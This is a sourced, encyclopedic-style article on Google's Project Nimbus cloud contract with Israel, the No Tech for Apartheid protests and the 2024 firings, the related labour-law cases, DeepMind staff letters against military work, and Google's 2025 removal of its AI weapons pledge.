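# Project Nimbus protests, firings and Google DeepMind staff letters on military contracts

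## Google's 2018 weapons pledge and the Project Nimbus contract

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Some Google employees have opposed it from the start, many through the No Tech for Apartheid campaign, because they believe the technology could help Israel violate Palestinians' rights. Google says the contract is not aimed at weapons or intelligence work. The dispute later spread to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, where staff wrote letters against military contracts and sought union recognition in Britain.

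Google employees had successfully opposed a military contract before the Nimbus protests. The company was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, Pichai published the company's AI Principles, AP reported.

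In the principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to humans. It also ruled out technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and those whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law. The principles did not rule out all military work, and Google said it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

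The pledge covered what Google itself designed or deployed, and its limits on weapons depended largely on a technology's principal purpose. Google also said it would consider, among other factors, whether it was offering general-purpose tools or building something custom. A commercial cloud is a very general-purpose product, so the pledge did not clearly forbid selling one to an army. The pledge was in force when Google bid for Nimbus, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

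### The tender and the services

Israel began the project in 2019 to move its public bodies onto the commercial cloud, where they would rent storage and computing power from an outside supplier. The military was involved from the start. In *Nimbus Tender*, Israel's Government Procurement Administration lists the Defence Ministry and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among its partners in the project.

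In April 2021 the Finance Ministry announced that Amazon Web Services and Google had beaten Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. The two companies were to set up data centres in Israel, with an initial investment of 4 billion shekels, and keep the government's information inside the country, NDTV reported. In May the government said it had signed the deal, which Scheer's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* (2021) described as serving the public sector and the military. Google's announcement, Daniels's *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (2021), listed healthcare, transport and education but did not mention the military. It gave an initial term of seven years, which Israel may extend to a total of 23. Data centres in Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany were to provide the services until the Israeli ones were ready. Google opened its Tel Aviv site in 2022, according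 to CTech's *Google launches new Cloud Region in Israel*.

Under Project Nimbus, Google supplied videoconferencing, storage and analysis for large amounts of data, and computing power to run AI tools, including software that detects objects in images and video. These details come from internal Google documents that The New York Times described in *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* (2024).

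### The reported terms

Much of what outsiders know about the contract's terms comes from Israeli officials and leaked documents. Two restrictions became public almost at once, in May 2021, when reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the Finance Ministry, whether the companies could shut down their services. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," Ganz replied, adding that the companies also could not deny service to particular government bodies. Data Center Dynamics relayed the exchange from The Times of Israel. The second restriction matters more to the staff protests because it means Google cannot keep the health ministry as a customer and turn the army away.

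Officials said the deal would keep services running even if the companies came under pressure to boycott Israel, The Times of Israel reported. That July, Boaz Maoz, Google's country director for cloud services in Israel, said Google would fulfil the whole contract even if some employees opposed working with Israel. He was speaking in an interview with Orbach (2021), *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*.

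The contract's terms on suspension became public in October 2025, when Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, working with Local Call and The Guardian, described leaked Israeli Finance Ministry papers that included a finalised version of the contract. According to the papers, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. If they restricted it, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The Finance Ministry concluded in an analysis that Israel may use any service as it likes, so long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

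Microsoft's case shows why the clause matters to Israel. In September 2025 Microsoft, which has separate contracts with Israel, cut off the Israeli military's access to some products after the same three outlets reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the Nimbus contract, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept the stricter conditions.

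In the one conflicting account, The New York Times reported that Israel did grant Google a right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service and its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with the cloud. A finalised contract is better evidence of what the parties agreed than documents prepared for Google's executives. But both reports could be right, depending on which terms of service count. The Intercept, in *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), found a 63-page Israeli overview of the contract under which only "adjusted" terms of service apply. The Finance Ministry told the outlet that the adjusted terms are confidential. A Google lawyer had warned executives in December 2020 that winning the contract would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government".

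Even if Google has a right to suspend, that right may be narrow. In an internal review written after the award, Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would violate the acceptable use policy, because a government was unlikely to post harmful content. They also wrote that Israel's requirements would prevail if they conflicted with Google's terms. The Intercept published these passages in *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

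The Nimbus contract reportedly requires cloud companies to signal to Israel when they hand its data to a foreign court or police force. Israeli officials asked for this signal, which became known as the "wink", because orders to hand over data often forbid the company to tell the customer. A company under such a gag order must pay Israel a sum in shekels within 24 hours of handing over the data. The sum is the country's dialling code followed by zeros, so it is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the company concludes that the order forbids even this signal, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), so Israel learns that its data was handed over but not to which country.

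According to the leaked papers, Israeli officials recognised that their demands "might collide" with US law. Legal experts, including former US prosecutors, told The Guardian that the signal was highly unusual and could breach a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret. Others thought it was clever and might comply with the letter of the law.

Google said it was "false" to imply that it had taken part in anything illegal, and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. It would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no processes to get around its confidentiality obligations. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the code. The Finance Ministry called the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law "baseless", but said both suppliers are under "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's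 vital interests.

Google's internal reviews give the story some support. They record a duty to notify Israel as early as possible of legal scrutiny abroad, and to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests". Google's staff warned that the disclosure rules could lead the company to breach international legal orders. The reviews do not mention coded payments, as far as The Intercept's account shows.

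### Google's statement and the evidence of military use

Google has answered questions about Nimbus with nearly the same statement for years. In the version it gave The Intercept for *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024), Google said the contract covers workloads that Israeli ministries run on its commercial cloud, under the company's terms of service and acceptable use policy. It said the contract was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" related to weapons or intelligence services.

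A few weeks earlier, Google had worded the denial slightly differently, telling TIME that the work was not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" of that kind, which leaves out unclassified ones. Neither version excludes the army's payroll or email. "Directed at" also describes only the contract's purpose, so the statement could be true even if a customer later used the service for something else.

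Israel's Defence Ministry is a Google Cloud customer. TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* (2024) described a draft contract dated 27 March 2024, nearly six months into the war in Gaza. The ministry already had a "landing zone", a secure entry point through which it could store data and use AI services on Google Cloud. It wanted to give multiple units access, and Google was to bill it more than $1 million for consulting, after a 15% discount under Nimbus. TIME's copy was unsigned, but a Google employee had commented that the parties would sign offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal". TIME found no evidence that the military used Google Cloud to choose targets, and the draft did not specify any military application. Google declined to comment further on the contract.

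Google forecast $525 million from the Defence Ministry between 2021 and 2028, against $208 million from the rest of the central government, according to documents The New York Times saw. It expected $1.26 billion over seven years from all Nimbus customers, including local governments and some healthcare providers. Defence therefore made up about two-fifths of the forecast, yet the examples of customers Google gave TIME were finance, healthcare, transport and education. The forecast does not show how the ministry would use the services.

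The Intercept found that Nimbus contractually requires two state-owned arms companies, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), to buy any cloud services they need from the Nimbus suppliers. To buy elsewhere, they need an exemption from two government committees. Rafael makes the Spike missile and IAI makes the Heron drone, and Israel has used both companies' weapons in Gaza. The tender document does not specify which supplier serves them or what services they receive. In 2025, The Intercept reported that IAI was a Google customer through Nimbus. That is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of "not relevant to weapons", although IAI may use the services for administrative work such as accounting and payroll.

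In January 2021, Google's own reviewers warned executives that customers could use its cloud to facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank. The company would have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software, and could not restrict what the Defence Ministry or the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet), the domestic intelligence service, moved onto it. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google had hired to assess the deal, advised it to withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military, check how customers used the services, and write the AI Principles into the contract.

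That last proposal would have closed the gap in the weapons pledge by binding Israel as well as Google. The New York Times reported that Israel did not add the principles. Google had withheld AI tools from sensitive customers in other countries but not in Israel, and by 2022 the Defence Ministry had access to Google Cloud's full suite of AI tools, according to The Intercept. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes compliance with its AI Principles.

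Google's statement about classified work may be accurate for Nimbus. According to the internal documents, unclassified Defence Ministry and Shin Bet workloads fall under Nimbus, and classified ones fall under a separate contract code-named "Natrolite". Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its part in Natrolite. But under Nimbus, the company was to form a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with Google and would train with Israel's security agencies. In October 2024 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, assured staff that everything on its public cloud falls under the company's acceptable use policy and terms of service. However, Google sees so little of its customer's work that it has few ways of knowing whether the customer complies.

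Documents obtained by The Washington Post indicate that, soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an employee in Google's cloud division pressed colleagues to give Israel's Defence Ministry more access to Vertex, Google's platform for AI models. The employee warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*. The documents record more requests during 2024. They are good evidence that Google's staff knowingly served a military customer in wartime, but they reveal little about how the ministry used the tools.

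Some of the strongest testimony about use in the field does not distinguish between the suppliers. An Israeli army computing commander said that the technology companies' cloud and AI services had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, and several security sources told Abraham and colleagues that the army made extensive use of Nimbus infrastructure. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the military was using the face recognition in Google Photos to identify Palestinians in Gaza. Google would not tell The Intercept whether it allowed this. But Google Photos is a consumer product, so the report does not show that the military did this through Nimbus.

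Several of the most specific findings concern only Amazon. Rafael announced in June 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon's cloud. The Intercept (2025) obtained internal financial data and emails showing that Amazon supplied software to both Rafael and IAI in 2024 and 2025. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move its intercepted phone calls to Amazon when Microsoft blocked its access.

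On 16 November 2026 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, 2026). The military wanted to use Amazon's face recognition tools to track and monitor Palestinians. The photographs reportedly came from Israeli checkpoints, where soldiers routinely scan faces, and went to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv (Nordlund, *Israel tog hjälp av Amazon för att identifiera palestinier*, 2026).

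## The workers' campaign, Ariel Koren's departure and the April 2024 firings

Google and Amazon employees made their opposition to Project Nimbus public on 12 October 2021, in a letter published by The Guardian. More than 90 workers at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally, but they stayed anonymous in public because they feared retaliation. They called on both companies to pull out of Nimbus and "cut all ties with the Israeli military" (Wisconsin Muslim Journal, *We are Google and Amazon workers. We condemn Project Nimbus*).

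The signers argued that Nimbus would make it easier for Israel to watch Palestinians and to expand its settlements. Common Dreams (2021) reported that they also called the companies' pursuit of work for the Pentagon, US immigration enforcement and police departments "a disturbing pattern of militarization".

No Tech for Apartheid grew out of the letter within days. "Apartheid" is the organisers' word for Israel's treatment of Palestinians. The campaign is backed by Jewish Voice for Peace and the Muslim-led MPower Change, advocacy groups that HR Dive describes as Palestinian rights organisations. Workers had first raised their objections internally without success, so they sought outside pressure. They followed the model of No Tech for ICE, a campaign by the Latino rights group Mijente against technology companies' work for the US immigration agency. Employees circulated petitions at work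 while supporters demonstrated outside company offices and conferences. Later the campaign also targeted recruitment. In June 2024 it announced that more than 1,100 students and young workers had pledged not to take jobs or internships at Google or Amazon until the companies left Nimbus.

The campaign was much smaller than the one against Project Maven, in which thousands of Google employees had signed a petition. By March 2022, hundreds of employees at two companies had signed the Nimbus letter, while Google's parent, Alphabet, alone employed more than 150,000 people. Fear of retaliation may have kept some sympathisers from signing. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees had formed in early 2021, did not lead the campaign. It was reluctant to take on controversial contracts and focused its formal efforts on protections for contractors and interns, according to the Los Angeles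 Times' *A worker objected to Google's Israel military contract* (2022).

### Ariel Koren's case

Ariel Koren led the drafting of the October letter and was one of two Google employees who spoke about it openly to the press. She had been at the company for about six years, marketing its classroom tools in Latin America. She had worked from Mexico City until the start of the pandemic, when Google approved her move to San Francisco. In May 2021, after an Israeli assault on Gaza killed more than 250 people, she called on Google to express solidarity with Palestinians. Koren is Jewish, as is Gabriel Schubiner, a software engineer who also criticised the contract. Both said being Jewish made it easier for them than for Palestinian colleagues to reject accusations of antisemitism.

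In early November 2021, a few weeks after the letter appeared, Koren joined what she expected to be a routine video call with her manager. By her account, the manager said the team's business in Brazil had been growing and that her role was moving to São Paulo. She had 17 business days to commit to the move or lose the position. Most people outside Google first learned of this in March 2022, when the Los Angeles Times reported it.

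Koren complained to Google's human resources department on 22 November. She argued that the business reason made no sense because her team worked largely remotely and had no in-person events planned in São Paulo. She accused the company of punishing her for protesting against Nimbus and for reporting a member of her team for alleged harassment and discrimination that March. She also said that within days of the call, before she had given an answer, Google had told some colleagues she would no longer have a place on the team. When she asked why, her manager reportedly replied, "You mean you actually would consider moving to Sao Paulo?"

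With the union's help, Koren also took the matter to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that decides whether an employer unlawfully punished workers for acting together. The NLRB docket *Google, Inc* (2021) does not name her, but it fits her case because the Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet Workers Union's parent, filed the charge in San Francisco on 23 November 2021.

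More than 500 Google workers had signed a petition supporting Koren by March 2022. About 750 eventually signed, along with more than 25,000 people from outside the company, according to MediaPost's *Google Employee Who Protested A Contract With Israel Resigns*. Anna Eshoo, who represented Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Sundar Pichai that employees have a right to object to their employer's work without risking retaliation.

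Google said it had investigated Koren's claims thoroughly and found no retaliation. It did not answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about the November meeting or the decision to relocate the job. On 28 April 2022 the NLRB's staff dismissed the charge rather than prosecute it, so no judge heard the evidence.

EoZ News (2022), a partisan pro-Israel blog, wrote that, according to the NLRB's dismissal letter, Google decided to move the role before Koren complained about Israel and Nimbus. If the blog read the dismissal letter correctly, this seriously weakens her claim, but how much depends on when Google made the decision, because Koren had been speaking up for Palestinians since at least May 2021, five months before the letter on Nimbus.

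Koren resigned on 30 August 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the São Paulo office had let her work remotely, so she had not had to move. Her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, still held that Google had forced her out, and blamed retaliation by managers and harassment by colleagues in *Jewish Google worker forced to resign after opposing company's $1.2 billion contract* (2022). The timing of the ultimatum and the manager's reported remark gave her supporters reason to be suspicious, but nobody has established that Google moved the job because of her activism.

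### The sit-ins and the firings

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of Israel's war in Gaza, the dispute inside Google grew to include the treatment of employees as well as the contract. Joelle Skaf, a senior software engineer who is suing the company, has given one of the more detailed accounts of that treatment. Skaf, who is Arab American, says Google let pro-Israel colleagues harass her, according to Ynetnews' *Ex-Google staffer sues tech giant for alleged anti-Palestinian bias*. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) includes a judge's summary of her allegations.

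On 12 October 2023, Google's internal moderators advised employees to avoid discussing the events in Israel and Palestine. That December, Skaf reported a colleague's message saying "Israel will prevail". The moderators left it up, apparently because it predated their advice. Skaf then posted a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail". The moderators removed her post as disruptive and temporarily banned her from the platform.

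In March 2024 Skaf asked on an internal forum whether Google should cancel Nimbus to avoid "complicity in war crimes". Some colleagues accused her of supporting terrorists. Two days later Google's security staff told her that the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, had published her name, work location, profile picture and internal posts. She complained to Google's Employee Relations department about this and about ethnic harassment. She alleges that the department never responded and that the company dropped discussions about transferring her to a job with better prospects.

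The same month, Google fired Eddie Hatfield, a software engineer in its cloud division, for interrupting an Israeli technology conference in New York. A widely shared video shows Hatfield shouting, "I refuse to build technology that empowers genocide." TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* first made Hatfield's identity public. Two other workers told the magazine they had resigned within the past month in protest against Nimbus.

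On 16 April 2024, No Tech for Apartheid led protests at Google's offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. In New York, Skaf and others sat down on the tenth floor, handed out leaflets and gave speeches. In Sunnyvale, about 20 employees walked into the office of Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, who was not there. They hung banners that read "drop Project Nimbus", "end worker retaliation" and "no AI for military", according to Courthouse News.

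One of the Sunnyvale protesters stood in Kurian's doorway and read out their demands on a livestream. They wanted Google to abandon Nimbus, end what they called a culture of intimidation that silenced Arab, Palestinian and Muslim employees, and deal with the contract's effects on workers' mental health. They posted a link on Kurian's whiteboard to a document titled "Google Disregards Worker Safety", which referred to the Daily Wire leak.

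The sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale lasted nearly ten hours. Alba and Love (2024) reported in *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* that police arrested nine people for trespassing that evening. Google put several workers on leave, and on the evening of 17 April it fired 28 employees. It fired more over the next few days, and organisers put the total at about 50.

Pichai wrote to all staff on 18 April, mainly about a reorganisation. He also told them that Google was a business, not a place to disrupt colleagues, use the company as a personal platform or debate politics. Google had long encouraged staff to argue openly, and many employees saw the memo as a change.

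Google said that protesters at the sit-ins had physically impeded other employees' work, kept them out of its facilities and refused several requests to leave. But one worker told Alba and Love that the protesters had obstructed nobody and had left as soon as anyone asked them to. The claim about leaving is very unlikely to be true of the nine protesters whom police arrested for trespassing, though it may be true of others.

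Google and the campaign also disagree about whom Google fired. Google said it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that the workers it fired were "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings", HR Dive reported. The campaign says Google also fired people who took no part in the sit-ins. Two employees who joined the Sunnyvale protest said a group had gathered on Kurian's floor to show support, and that some of those fired had been outside Google's offices. Security staff had scanned only some people's badges, so it was unclear how Google identified the rest.

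The dispute may partly be over what counts as being involved. Google could count someone who stood near Kurian's office in support as involved in a disruption, while the campaign would say the person was not in the sit-in. But if some of the fired workers were outside the buildings, Google's statement is wrong about them. Google told the workers it was keeping the matter as confidential as possible, so outsiders cannot check individual cases.

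### Whether US law protected the protesters

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. An employer that fires them for doing so breaks the law, and the NLRB can order it to reinstate them with back pay. The protection applies only if the employees are trying to improve their working conditions, or their lot as employees in some other way. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court said that the law does not protect a protest whose connection to the employees' own interests is too thin.

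An objection to a customer contract is a difficult case under this test because it is usually meant to help people other than the employees. John Logan, a labour scholar at San Francisco State University, told Alba and Love that technology workers could argue that, for them, having some say over how others use the products of their work is a key workplace issue.

An earlier case against Google might have tested that argument, but it ended in settlements, without a ruling on the question of customer contracts. The NLRB prosecuted the company over its dismissal of five employees, alleging among other things that Google had fired workers for protesting its relationship with US Customs and Border Protection. Fortune (2021) reported that one of the five, Laurence Berland, settled in 2021. The other four settled in March 2022 on undisclosed terms, according to Masmoudi (2022) in *Today's News &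 Commentary*.

The closest recent guidance concerns Microsoft. In 2024 the company fired two employees who had held a protest on its campus in Redmond, Washington, against its cloud contracts with Israel. Security staff had repeatedly told them to move the protest to public land. The workers belonged to No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign that No Tech for Apartheid had helped launch. In July 2026 the NLRB's Division of Advice, which counsels the agency's regional offices on difficult cases, concluded in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that the firings were lawful.

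The division found that the protesters wanted to make Microsoft cut ties with Israel, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and raise money for relief. None of these aims concerned their own working conditions. The invitation linked indirectly to an older petition with a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees, but the division thought this connection too remote. It also rejected the argument that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation and, in turn, employees' pay. It wrote that, under earlier rulings, the law does not protect attempts to influence a company's overall direction or its product, even if they also affect its finances.

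The division had to work around a precedent more favorable to employees. In *Home Depot USA* (2024), the NLRB sided with an employee who had refused to remove the letters "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron after staff complained of racial discrimination at the store. According to Labor Relations Update's *When is a protest in the workplace not a workplace protest* (2026), the NLRB held that the law protects a protest if one of its objectives concerns working conditions, even when other objectives matter more. In 2025, a federal appeals court refused to enforce the decision, but on other grounds.

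Under the *Home Depot* standard, the Google workers have a better argument than the Microsoft ones. Two of the three demands they read out in Kurian's office concerned the treatment of employees, and one of their banners was about retaliation. Claims Journal reported that in their charge to the NLRB, they described the protest as "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". Google could reply by citing a 2012 appeals court ruling, quoted in the Microsoft memo, that employees cannot gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one". The mental health demand is especially open to this reply because the workers attributed the harm to the contract itself.

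The standard may not last, because the NLRB's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, disagrees with *Home Depot* and plans to ask the board to overturn it. The Microsoft memo is not binding, but it indicates how she will probably approach similar cases (Decker, 2026, *September 4, 2026*). Her approach matters for the fired Google workers because her office decides which charges to prosecute.

Workers protesting for a protected aim can still lose legal protection because of how they protest. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court held that a company could fire workers who had seized its buildings in a sit-down strike and refused to leave. The NLRB is more lenient toward peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises. Under its 2005 *Quietflex* decision, it weighs factors including how long the workers stayed, whether they kept others from working or the employer from using its property, and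 whether anyone had warned them to leave. The length of the sit-ins and the arrests favour Google. Their protection would also depend on whether the protesters blocked their colleagues, which the two sides dispute.

Fired workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) in New York on 29 April 2024, alleging that Google had dismissed them for their "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest. The NLRB's matching docket, *Google, LLC* (2024), lists the case as open and shows no document after the charge. Such dockets do not record every step, but no ruling or settlement has become public.

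The fired workers have got further in the courts under a different law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to retaliate against people who oppose discrimination at work. A group of them sued, saying they had been protesting against Google's treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. They had first complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination claims, and it allowed them to go to court, according to Legal Newsline. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the protest was unreasonable given the company's interest in "a harmonious and efficient operation".

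In September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman, in California, let the Title VII claims proceed because the court needed more facts, HR Dive reported. She dismissed some state and local claims, including the New York claims, because none of the plaintiffs had lived or worked for Google there. She thought it was too soon to decide whether the workers had lost Title VII's protection by protesting inside the offices, according to Law360's *Anderson et al v. Google LLC* (2025). Skaf, who had helped plan the sit-ins and lost her job on 17 April 2024, sued separately in New York. In July 2026 Judge Jesse Furman let part of her suit proceed and dismissed the rest.

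## The DeepMind staff letters and the removal of the weapons pledge

DeepMind's staff could cite a promise older than Google's weapons pledge. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly made it a condition that their technology would never be used for military purposes. According to Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, co-founder Demis Hassabis, who still runs the lab, has described the condition as ruling out "military or intelligence purposes" (*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). TIME reported that it covered military and surveillance uses.

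The lab gradually lost the independence that might have protected this promise. Its leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their technology, but the board met only once before Google's AI Principles replaced it, TIME reported. The principles ruled out weapons but allowed sales to armed forces, so they were weaker than the 2014 condition. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other AI team. Google Cloud now sells DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Defence Ministry. In April 2024 a DeepMind employee told TIME that military work was no longer really the lab's decision.

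Hassabis has since defended relying on trust instead of formal guarantees. In a passage from the biography *The Infinity Machine*, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he doubted that a governance board would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He had decided that he could do more for safety by earning Google's trust and taking part in its decisions. Turner replied that someone in that position faces the same pressure, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake.

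### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab's staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 that asked their leaders to drop the company's military contracts. Google had fired the sit-in protesters a month earlier. TIME revealed the letter that August. The signers named no army and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". But they linked to TIME's report on the Israeli Defence Ministry's contract with Google, and to articles alleging that Israel used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza.

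The signers argued that any involvement with armed forces or weapons makers damaged DeepMind's position as a leader in responsible AI and went against the AI Principles. This overstated the principles, in which Google had also said it would keep working with the military. The signers' argument about Google's standard statement on Project Nimbus was stronger. They pointed out that the statement "does not deny the allegations that its technology enables any form of violence", or surveillance that violates international norms. The 2018 ban on such surveillance, unlike the one on weapons, did not depend on a technology's principal purpose.

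The staff demanded that DeepMind's leaders investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a new body to prevent such access in future.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME saw, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But the letter was mainly about what customers did with DeepMind's technology, not what DeepMind itself built, and if the leaked Nimbus papers are right, Google could hardly enforce those rules in Israel's case. Four people told TIME in August that Google had met none of the letter's demands.

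### What Google changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its *AI Principles* and deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, including the weapons pledge. The table compares the 2018 text with its replacement.

| 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google will not pursue AI likely to cause overall harm. Where there is a material risk of harm, it will proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and with safety constraints. | Google will develop and deploy AI where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It will use testing, monitoring and safeguards to limit harmful outcomes. |
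| It will not pursue weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people. | No equivalent |
| It will not pursue technologies for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. | No equivalent, though Google promises in general terms to promote privacy and security |
| It will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. | It will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles, with users' goals and with social responsibility. |
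| It is not developing AI for use in weapons, but will work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. | No equivalent |
| It will consider whether it is offering general-purpose tools or building something custom. | Not in the principles, but Google said separately that it would still take this into account |

The 2025 clause on international law keeps most of the 2018 wording, so the change is easy to miss. In 2018 Google ruled out technologies whose purpose violated international law. It now promises a process for following that law, but the process must also serve "user goals", which may be the problem when the user is an army. The 2025 wording was still in force on 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas captured a copy.

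Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new version in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and international bodies had published common standards that companies could follow. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

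They did not mention dropping the ban on weapons and surveillance, as Bicheno (2025) noted in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*. In an interview that Turner quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said he was "very disappointed" by the change. He had no inside information, but speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons.

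Hassabis explained himself further the following week in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that many companies now offered capable models, rather than a few, and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He said Google could help defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

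These arguments support working with governments more than they support removing the pledge. Google had explicitly allowed itself to do military cybersecurity work in 2018, and nothing in the old list prevented it from defending people against biological attacks. Hassabis's point about widely available models is stronger, because Google does less to keep AI from an army by refusing to supply it if the army can buy it elsewhere. But this point applies least to advanced or custom systems that few other companies can build.

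In April 2025 TIME asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition to pursue human-level AI. He said he had not, adding, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said their fundamental requirement had always been that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Turner objected that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. He also argued that weighing benefits against harms case by case is not a principle, because a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

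Hassabis is right that both versions weigh benefits against risks and refer to international law. But in 2018 Google applied that weighing to projects with a risk of general harm. It ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance separately, with no exception for projects with large benefits, and the new version dropped those bans.

### The letter against classified work

Google's work for the Pentagon grew quickly after the rewrite. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts with the same purpose and maximum value. The Intercept obtained the contracts through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service that runs on Google's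 Gemini models. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents for unclassified work to the Pentagon's three million personnel, according to The Next Web.

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to give up its contractual limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors.

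Turner then organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed similar red lines. About 250 employees in DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also gave Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on military AI. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

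On 27 April, while Google was negotiating over classified work, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse it. Signers came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the number of signers later reached about 1,000 (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

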